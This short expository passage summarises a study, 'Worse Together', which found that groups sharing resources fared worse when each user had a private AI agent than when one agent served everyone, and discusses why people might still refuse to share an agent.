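Whom an agent works for may also matter. In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. This is expected in a cooperation problem, because a private agent can gain at other users' expense, while a shared one has nobody to exploit. But people would first have to agree to share an agent, and anyone who expects a better deal from a private one has a reason to refuse.
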